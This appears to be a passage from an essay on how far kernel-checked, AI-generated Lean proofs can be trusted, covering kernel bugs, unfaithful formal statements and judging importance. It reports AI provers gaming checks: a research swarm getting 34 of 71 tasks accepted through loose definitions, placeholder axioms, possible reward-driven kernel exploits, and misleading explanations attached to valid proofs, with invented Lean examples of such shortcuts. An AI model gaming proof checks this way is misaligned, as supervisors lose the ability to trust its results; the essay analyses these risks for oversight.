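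They are right that some trust always remains, but their list of what a mathematician must trust is too long. It includes the reasoning of the AI that wrote the proof, which a kernel neither receives nor relies on. They also attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz file to blind spots it shared with the official kernel, but de Moura found two unrelated bugs. The difference matters because shared blind spots would make a second kernel almost useless. Thompson's problem is also less severe when several kernels, written in different languages and built with different compilers, check the same file, because an attacker would have to compromise all of them.

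### What a second checker adds

Suppose that two kernels each accept one invalid proof in a thousand, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that both accept a given invalid proof is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This is a reasonable estimate for an honest prover that makes random mistakes. It is far too optimistic for a prover that is looking for a way through. If the prover can try a million different invalid proofs, the chance that at least one gets past both kernels is

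1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A clever prover can succeed with far fewer attempts by studying the kernels one at a time. On average it needs about 1,000 attempts to find a gap in the first kernel and another 1,000 to find one in the second. If it can then write a single proof that exploits both gaps, it has needed about 2,000 attempts, because the two searches add together instead of multiplying to a million as they do for random mistakes. Kumar's file combined two unrelated gaps in this way. Kumar believes the AI found both by coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

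The figures are worse if the kernels' mistakes are related. If half of the invalid proofs that the first kernel accepts also pass the second, both accept one invalid proof in 2,000, so the second kernel only halves the risk. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is not really independent, because it derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. In the Riemann certification, lean4lean's acceptance was therefore weaker evidence than nanoda's.

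A very strong prover will probably find any exploitable flaw in a kernel, so the most important question is whether the kernel has one. Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all did, though before the summer of 2026 many people would have thought this quite unlikely. This is the best argument for verified kernels, because a correct proof that a kernel's algorithm is sound rules out any flaw in the algorithm, while adding another ordinary kernel only means that the prover has to find one more flaw.

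Checkers also have an advantage in timing. Once a proof is public, its author can't change it, but other people can keep writing new kernels and running them on the same file. Sutherland published the Riemann export with a digital fingerprint, so anyone can confirm they are checking the same data. To escape detection permanently, a cheating prover would have to deceive kernels that did not exist when it wrote the proof. Late detection is still useful in mathematics, where people can withdraw a theorem, but it helps less if someone has already used the proof to justify running a dangerous program.

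Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written five days after Kumar's file appeared, he defends an older design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", and only by applying rules of inference. Other code can call these rules in any order but has no other way to produce a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs.

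Lean stores complete proof terms so that other kernels can check them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also thinks that designs like Lean's put too much into the kernel. In systems such as HOL Light, people build complicated data types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction.

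De Moura replied to this kind of criticism two days later, saying that the Collatz file needed two separate bugs and that nanoda caught all the mistakes OpenAI's AI found in the official kernel. This partly answers Paulson by showing that an independent kernel can catch errors the official one misses, though people found these errors by searching for them, not because nanoda rejected a proof that someone was relying on. De Moura also argued that storing proof terms lets the kernel run as a separate program, isolated from the code that produced the proof.

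Isolating the checker from the prover seems decisive for overseeing an untrusted AI. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof could run several kernels on a file that could not execute code. In Milner's design, they would have had to rerun the prover's own code for each check, unless the system also recorded the proof. Paulson's argument for smaller kernels is stronger, because the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature he would leave out. Lean's developers have come some way toward this position, and Arthur Adjedj is now working with them on simpler kernels.

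Hales defends the logic behind Lean rather than its software. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory much like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory. This is a good reason to trust the rules the kernel is supposed to follow, but it doesn't protect against programming mistakes, which caused the 2026 bugs.

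### Whether AI systems exploit these bugs unasked

People deliberately searched for most of the flaws described here. A supervisor also needs to know whether an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try this with Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The apparent examples were publicity stunts in which someone had made an agent look sneaky.

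This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who would probably hear about such cases early. But a successful exploit would look like an ordinary accepted proof, and companies don't publish most of what their models do in training. Max, one of the two people who made the bet described earlier, points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them. A model in training might have found some of them while trying to earn rewards without writing valid proofs.

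Max is betting $256 that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max expects companies to train models heavily on Lean and thinks this training teaches them to cheat.

The other, Thomas, who reviews code for Mathlib, also expects AI systems to cheat and more bugs to appear, but is betting that experts will notice in time. He thinks exploits tend to be fragile and to need unusual code. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz file causes an error when written as ordinary Lean source. Experts can examine an exported proof in many such ways without running any of the attacker's code. Thomas worries most about volume, because people can audit a short file well but not a hundred million lines.

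## Does the formal statement say what people meant?

However many kernels accept a proof, someone still has to read the statement it proves. Buzzard's Xena Project post shows how even a short one can go wrong. With different names, the example is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition because a false statement can be well-formed. Adding the conditions `x > 0` and `y > 0` fixes the statement.

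This slip is fairly harmless, because an AI could only fail to prove the statement or disprove it, and people would then look at the statement again. Slips that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, as two changes to the repaired version show.

| Slip | Effect on the statement | What a sound kernel could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing zero | False | Only a disproof |
| Writing `n > 3` instead of `n ≥ 3` | True, but leaves out cubes | A proof of less than Fermat's Last Theorem |
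| Adding the condition `x < 0` | True, because no natural number is negative | A trivial proof with no content |

Careful people make slips of the second kind. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture shows that spheres can fill at most a fraction π/√18 + c/r of a ball of radius r, where π/√18, about 74%, is the density of the greengrocer's pyramid. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the intended theorem has a single constant c for all packings, but the formal one allows a different c for each. The formal theorem is therefore weaker, but still strong enough for the conjecture in its usual form, because c/r approaches zero for any one packing as the ball grows.

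Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an example from kinetic theory, the mathematics of large numbers of moving particles. A formal statement was trivially true because the class of test functions it referred to, as written, contained only the function that is zero everywhere. Lean accepted the statement, but a human reviewer noticed the problem.

### Statements that need new definitions

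Any mathematician who knows Lean could find the mistake in Buzzard's two lines. Checking a statement takes more work when it uses notions that Mathlib lacks. Each name in a formal statement stands for a definition, which uses further definitions, and a reader has to trace these back to ones that somebody trustworthy has already checked. The reader can stop at Mathlib's definitions because human experts have reviewed them. That is why the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, caused so little trouble. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers avoids most of the difficulty by asking for problems that need at most about a page of new setup.

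Formal statements in research mathematics often need far more code. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, fits in a sentence or two of ordinary mathematical English. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean version relied on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case, because an AI company, Axiom, has announced a formal proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's proof takes its statement from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of the library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of all the sporadic groups,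 most of which Mathlib still lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning is partly valid, though it sounds circular. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. The proof gives much less protection against a definition that is too loose. If one entry on the list accidentally covered many groups, the theorem would still be true but weaker, and might be easier to prove.

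### Ten results and 218 definitions

OpenAI's release of August 1, 2026 makes it possible to measure more exactly what a reader still has to do. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an internal model found the results, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

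OpenAI also put the formal statements in separate files. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, so someone who trusts the kernel can skip more than 99.7% of the code. The longest statement file is under 11 kilobytes, about a few printed pages.

Those pages are hard to read because they introduce 218 new definitions in support of 38 theorems. The file on spherical codes, which are arrangements of points on a sphere, has 60, and the file on the closest vector problem has 40. That problem is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some encryption meant to resist quantum computers depends on it being hard. OpenAI's theorem is that the problem is hard, but the file uses its own definitions of Turing machines and the class NP. A mistake in either definition could leave a valid theorem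 about a different kind of hardness. Other statements need far fewer new definitions, such as the one about Ramsey numbers, which adds only three.

Someone who knows both the field and Lean has to compare each new definition with the standard meaning. The release's records list its review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, but they concede that the label doesn't prove that nobody read them. They recommend using library definitions where available. That would help with closest vectors if Mathlib had the right notion of NP, but it can't help with notions that nobody has added.

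### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results led to a public argument about whether it was right. It concerns a way of turning a group, a collection of elements with a rule for combining them, into an object called its group von Neumann algebra. This step can lose information. Take the four labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, and consider two rules for adding them:

- **With carrying**, as in ordinary binary arithmetic but dropping any overflow, 01 + 01 = 10.
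- **Without carrying**, so that each digit is added separately, 01 + 01 = 00.

These are different groups, since under the second rule any label added to itself gives 00. Their algebras are the same, because when the order of addition doesn't matter in a finite group, its algebra depends only on the number of elements.

In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this loss can't happen for infinite groups that meet two conditions. The first, ICC (infinite conjugacy classes), roughly means that no element except the identity commutes with too much of the group. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is a form of rigidity. OpenAI's model used a much more elaborate version of the carrying trick to build infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and all have the same algebra.

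Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found what looked like an error in the critique's group theory. The critique appeared to be machine-written and came from an institution that seemed to exist only as a website. Kallel and El Louadi, who took no side on the mathematics, described the dispute as unresolved in late August. As far as they could tell, no qualified specialist had publicly read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

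Their own account suggests that the formal statement matches its informal meaning, though they present the case as one in which it may not. The statement includes the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way, so a sound kernel could not have accepted the proof unless the groups met that condition. They say the disagreement is about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups that the model built, which is what a kernel checks. The groups don't have to be ones that anyone had in mind, because any groups that meet the conditions and share an algebra refute the conjecture.

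A kernel can't check whether the file's 22 definitions are right. For example, Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the file's definition of property (T) considers only spaces on the same level as the group. The full definition has no such limit, so in principle a group could satisfy the formal definition but not the full one. The restriction is harmless for the countable groups in Connes's conjecture, because whenever such a group lacks property (T), a space small enough to exist on the lowest level shows it. A specialist can explain this in a few lines, but only after someone notices the restriction.

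The evidence now strongly favors OpenAI. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives another counterexample to the conjecture. Shuoxing Zhou found it with GPT-5.6 Sol and had drafted it before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's groups differ in how one part of the group acts on another, not in how elements add. Zhou checked the whole argument and used Lean for selected parts, so the conjecture would be false even if OpenAI's file contained a bad definition. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T), which contradicts the critique. The reference site MathWorld likewise treats them as a valid answer to a related question.

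### Lean code for a different theorem

On October 6 OpenAI released a much larger collection. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. People cite several figures for the release, and these count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Preprints |
| 372 | Problems that the preprints address |
| About 325 | Preprints with some Lean code, from Buzzard's estimate of 45% |
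| 290 | Theorems with Lean code, also from Buzzard |
| About 38 | Theorems among those 290 whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result |
| 3 | Preprints that OpenAI withdrew the next day, none with Lean code |

There are about twice as many preprints as problems because one problem can have several preprints. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, groups 73 preprints on theoretical computer science into 40 families and marks whether each family, rather than each preprint, has Lean code. One formalization can therefore belong to more than one preprint, which probably explains why Buzzard counts fewer theorems than preprints with code.

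The 38 theorems are about 13% of those with Lean code. In one case, a paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished. The kernel checked the proofs in these files correctly, but a reader who assumed that the Lean file beside the paper proved the result in its title would be wrong.

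Experts make that kind of assumption. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an August result that improved on a theorem he proved in 2016. Before working through the argument, Yuen presumed it was correct, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". This was a sensible first guess, because every result in that release had one. Someone who assumed the same about the October papers would wrongly believe that Lean's kernel had checked about 38 results.

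The three withdrawn manuscripts had no formal proofs. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. A kernel would have rejected a faithful formal version of that step. But one of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, so even stating its main result in Lean would have required some of the definitions that Mathlib lacks. Three withdrawals in a day are also weak evidence of how many of the other papers are wrong, since hardly anyone could have read them by then.

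### Shortcuts hidden in definitions

The gaps in the October files seem to be unfinished work. A prover that earns credit for every accepted theorem has a reason to create such gaps, and it can do so without touching the kernel. Here is an invented example:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n ≥ 1

def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
```

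The first definition counts every positive number as prime. The second looks like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it can be proved in a line or two because 1 and n − 1 always work.

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents in one research swarm, a large group of AI agents working together, got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. The figure comes from *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026). This count from a single swarm can't show how common the behavior is elsewhere, but it does show that the danger is practical. Although Breitner had not seen an agent exploit a kernel bug unasked, an agent that can choose its own definitions can get a task accepted without a real proof even when the kernel works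 correctly.

Such a shortcut is also harder to detect than an ordinary gap in a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another study in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and the placeholder appears in that list. A loose definition of a prime number doesn't appear there, because it changes what the theorem says without adding an assumption.

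Comparator's defense, in which the supervisor writes the statement separately, works here too if the supervisor also controls the definitions. This is easy when Mathlib already has them. When the statement needs thousands of new lines, the supervisor will be tempted to let an AI write those too. A supervisor who does so has to read them with the swarm's 34 tasks in mind.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

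A faithful formal statement still leaves open whether the paper that comes with it is right. Mathematicians read the paper, not the millions of characters of Lean, and the two can contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of it, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0, the factored expression equals −1 while p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

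They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The squared factor is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but this didn't confirm the written argument, because ChatGPT had repaired the argument while translating it.

Bastounis and colleagues then looked for differences of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid driven by a smooth outside force can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a point where the equations break down. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the work in Lean took another 17 hours. The written version is 166 pages long.

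One difference concerns an equation that the paper solves along the way. Given a function F on a two-dimensional surface, it looks for the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions then limit the solution as follows, where C and K are constants that may depend on m:

| Version | Estimate |
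|---|---|
| Written paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. This doesn't mean that the paper is wrong. Its argument splits F into waves of different frequencies k:

1. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F makes the waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4).
2. Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|.
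3. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies each wave by up to about (1 + |k|)ᵐ.

The powers add up to −(m + 4) + 1 + m = −3. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with power −4, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

Another difference is harder to assess. The paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure using a single quantity, B. The closest Lean theorem gives a different bound, proved by a different argument, that also depends on a second quantity, A. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper's relation between A and B is not enough to derive the paper's bound from the Lean one.

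Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof contains an error. They argue that the written proof has no such guarantee, so it needs the same peer review as any other paper. A mathematician can rely on Lean for the theorem, but someone would have to check the paper's pressure estimate separately before it could be relied on in another proof.

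They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every possible text faithfully. A particular paper may still be easy to translate. ChatGPT itself took under four minutes to find the mismatch in the estimate with the extra derivative.

The risk for oversight is that a supervisor will trust an AI's explanation because the kernel accepted its formal proof, even though the kernel doesn't check the explanation. A model could submit a valid proof with a plausible but false account of why the theorem holds, and the kernel's acceptance of the proof would make that account more convincing.

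### Who can read the statement

Kallel and El Louadi argue that making proofs easier to check doesn't make statements easier to read, so the number of expert readers limits how fast statements can be vetted. Suppose ten people in a field know both the mathematics and Lean, and each can spend ten days a year reading other people's statements. If each statement takes four days to read, the field can vet 25 a year, however fast machines produce proofs. Specialists in one field can't easily stand in for those in another, since someone who can judge a definition of property (T) may know nothing about lattice cryptography.

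They suggest labelling every machine-made result with how far this reading has gone. The lowest level would mean only that a kernel had accepted the proof. The second would be for results with separate statement files, the third for results whose statement a named expert has read, and the highest for results where someone has published an argument that the statement matches the question. They put the August results on the second level.

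Gusev and Bernal Neira are more willing to let AI agents do the reading. They propose that people recheck a random sample of the comparisons to find out whether agents already make fewer mistakes than experts. This is a good way to measure honest mistakes, but a poor defense against a model that deliberately misstates one theorem in a thousand, because the sample will rarely include the misstated one.

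Famous theorems are the easiest statements to vet. Thousands of people know what Fermat's Last Theorem means, textbooks give its exact wording, and anyone can test it on small numbers. The definitions are also widely used, so if Mathlib's definition of a prime number were wrong, proofs of other theorems that depend on it would probably have failed long ago.

A requirement for new software or a new AI system has none of these advantages. People may write it once, for one purpose, with definitions that no other theorem uses, and there is no textbook to compare it with. The compression theorem for zlib is one line long, yet a program that compresses nothing would satisfy it, and a reader can notice that only by asking what the program is for. An expert can check a formal version of Connes's conjecture against what Connes wrote, but the people who want a new requirement may never have settled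 exactly what they mean.

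## What a checked proof does not say about importance and understanding

A theorem can have a valid proof and a faithful statement and still be worthless. Lean's kernel checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 in the same way as it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A supervisor who receives thousands of accepted proofs therefore knows that the theorems are true, but not which ones are worth reading.

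### Billions of useless theorems

A short program can produce true and useless theorems without end. It can start by joining a theorem to itself:

```lean
theorem base : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
theorem pair : (2 + 2 = 4) ∧ (2 + 2 = 4) := And.intro base base
```

Here `rfl` tells Lean to compute both sides and check that they agree. In each round, the program joins every statement it has to every other and to itself. If it has s statements, the next round brings the total to s² + 1. The totals are therefore 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330, and the sixth round brings the total to more than 210 billion statements, all of which the kernel would accept.

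A supervisor could filter out this kind of padding, but other useless theorems are harder to exclude. Multiplying pairs of six-digit numbers gives about 405 billion equations after removing those that only swap the factors, and none of them restates another.

Suppose a system proves 10,000 theorems in a month, 100 of them important, and people have time to study 50. If they choose at random, they will find an important one about every two months. Suppose instead that a ranking program flags 80 of the 100 important theorems and 5% of the rest, for a total of 575. Studying 50 of those turns up about seven important ones, roughly 14 times as many as choosing at random, but nobody reads the 20 important theorems that the program missed. If the system that proves the theorems also ranks them, it largely determines what its supervisors see.

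Attention is already scarce. In October 2026 arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. At two papers a month, one submitter would need 30 years to post the 722 papers that OpenAI released that October. The cap applies regardless of a paper's importance.

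### What mathematicians mean by importance

Discussions of this topic usually start with the geometer William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston thought the central question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his comparison of measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Thurston also thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

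Thurston used his own career as an example. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought good problems remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from, and people wanted understanding more than answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more effort explaining his methods and left results for others to prove, and that field grew.

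Mathematicians in 2026 share several values, including methods that others can reuse and connections between fields. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, describes trying for years to solve a sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved. Cohn counts her solution as a gain for everyone because it opened up many lines of work. The Langlands program, a vast set of conjectured links between number theory and other parts of mathematics, is an example of connections between fields. Even so, Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, writes that solving every problem in it would no more "solve" number theory than the periodic table solved chemistry.

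Surprise matters too, but a surprising result can come without an explanation. In July 2026 Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief calculation confirms it. Terence Tao still thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote a "digestion" to explain it. Collas compares a counterexample to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, which doesn't help anyone decide where to look next. Collas thinks the scarcer skill is choosing which definitions are worth making.

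Practical use is sometimes only a small part of why a problem matters. In posts on September 3, Tao (2026) argued that settling whether solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can break down would not radically change weather or climate models, and that the problem was valuable to mathematicians mainly as a source of further advances. He feared that an AI might solve it in a way that ruined its value for that purpose.

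If these mathematicians are right, the importance of a result depends on its proof as well as its theorem. Two proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in value if only one contains a method that people can learn, and how much they learn from it depends on work they haven't done yet. A program that scores new results for importance has to predict that work.

### Programs that score interest

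The best-known early attempt was AM, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford in the mid-1970s. AM started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and rating them. It gave each possible task a priority between 0 and 1,000 and did the highest-rated one first. One rule was to examine the extreme cases of any interesting operation. After AM had arrived at the idea of a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few of them:

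| Number of divisors | Positive whole numbers that have that many |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, … |
| 3 | 4, 9, 25, 49, 121, … |

Numbers with two divisors are the primes, and those with three are the squares of primes. This connection raised AM's rating of primes. AM later conjectured that every number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, but had no way to prove either.

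Those are excellent choices, but they are weak evidence that AM's ratings matched human judgment in general. Lenat wrote the rules, could steer a run by expressing interest in a concept, and judged the results. AM also did much worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which small changes to a short definition often produce another meaningful piece of mathematics.

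Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston from the 1980s, had the narrower task of proposing inequalities about graphs and testing them on a stored collection of examples. Fajtlowicz's "Dalmatian" rule keeps an inequality only if it holds for every stored graph and, for at least one of them, gives a sharper bound than all the other inequalities.

In an invented example, a program looks for lower bounds on a graph's independence number, the largest number of points that can be chosen with no line between any two. The graph's average distance is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two points.

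| Graph | Independence number | Average distance | Average distance minus 1 | Most lines at one point, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Path of four points | 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Star with four arms | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3 |

All three bounds hold for these graphs. The program discards the average distance minus 1, because the average distance itself is always sharper. It keeps the other two, since one is sharpest for the path and the other for the star. The last bound is false in general. In a graph of four points with a line between every pair, the independence number is 1, which is below the bound's value of 2. Once someone adds that graph to the collection, the program drops the bound.

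The average-distance bound was a Graffiti conjecture that Fan Chung proved in 1988. Other well-known mathematicians also chose to work on the program's conjectures, which is better evidence that they are interesting than a programmer's own rating. But the Dalmatian rule only checks whether a bound improves on the others. It doesn't separate deep inequalities from lucky ones, so people still had to choose among the bounds that passed.

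Newer systems learn how to score whether a mathematical idea is interesting. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly improve small scoring programs. They tested how well each program guided a search to rediscover elementary number theory and finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). The best programs did notably better than hand-written ones. The test is clear, but it rewards programs for agreeing with what mathematicians found interesting long ago.

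*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra et al., 2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with ratings from people on a crowdsourcing site and competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models broadly agreed with people, but most didn't reproduce the spread of human ratings. The models' reasons also correlated only weakly with the ones people chose. The problems were for students and amateurs, so we can learn little from these results about whether current models can recognize an important research result.

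Collas raises a more lasting difficulty. A trained ranker learns from an existing stand-in for importance, but mathematicians value ideas they can build on, and nobody knows when the ranker runs whether they will build on a given idea. Developers could train a ranker to predict later use and check its forecasts after a few years. Such a ranker would probably still undervalue work that starts a new subject, because no community of mathematicians exists yet to use it.

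### A result people could read and one they could not

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 × 100 points with neighbours one unit apart has 19,800 such pairs. Shrinking the spacing to a fifth of a unit raises the count to 56,248, because the pairs now one unit apart were five units apart before, and they include diagonal pairs, since 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a well-chosen grid, and that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n to the power 1 + δ once n is large enough.

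Other people could learn from the short paper that a group of mathematicians published alongside the OpenAI model's disproof in May 2026. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) praise the result for contributing to understanding and say mathematicians have since built on it. They are much less impressed by some formal proofs of theorems that nobody seriously doubted. When Math Inc.'s AI formalized Viazovska's results on sphere packing, the people already working on the eight-dimensional case found it easier to discard the code than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value. Buzzard is working on his own formalization of that theorem, so he is not a neutral judge, but the discarded sphere-packing code is fairly direct evidence.

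The Riemann hypothesis proof came with no paper at all. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released only Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed it with two other results that mathematicians had obtained with heavy use of AI. Both concern fluids with no outside force acting on them, unlike OpenAI's September result. The order runs from the most "digested" to the least:

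| Result | What people could read on November 20 |
|---|---|
| The Euler equations, for fluids without friction, can break down in finite time | A human-readable proof, with a Lean version |
| The Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction, can do so too | A technically readable paper with a broadly clear strategy, still in need of proper writing, and a Lean version |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

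All three results came with Lean proofs, so the order reflects how much people could learn from each one, not how sure they could be of it. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that a fellow mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

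### Explaining the Riemann proof

On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original, and a "readable" one of about 300,000. At one line per second, the compact edition would take 21 hours to read, compared with 197 days for the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted it and that its theorem statements are identical to the originals. The edition meant to be readable is the longer of the two, which suggests that the shortest proof isn't always the easiest to follow.

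The outline of the argument is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into 14 components and sums it up in three steps:

1. **Bound a count of primes.** The proof considers certain weighted counts of primes up to x and shows that they exceed their expected value by at most about √x, throughout some arbitrarily late stretches of numbers. This step uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.
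2. **Rule out zeros on the right.** If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, the counts would have to break that bound somewhere in those stretches.
3. **Use symmetry.** Zeros in the region that matters come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which the second step has ruled out, so every real part is 1/2.

Mathematicians can follow the second and third steps with fairly standard tools. The first step contains the main difficulty, and the explanations so far don't prove it. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with help from three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves a crucial arithmetic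 bound unproved. Readers of either work still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

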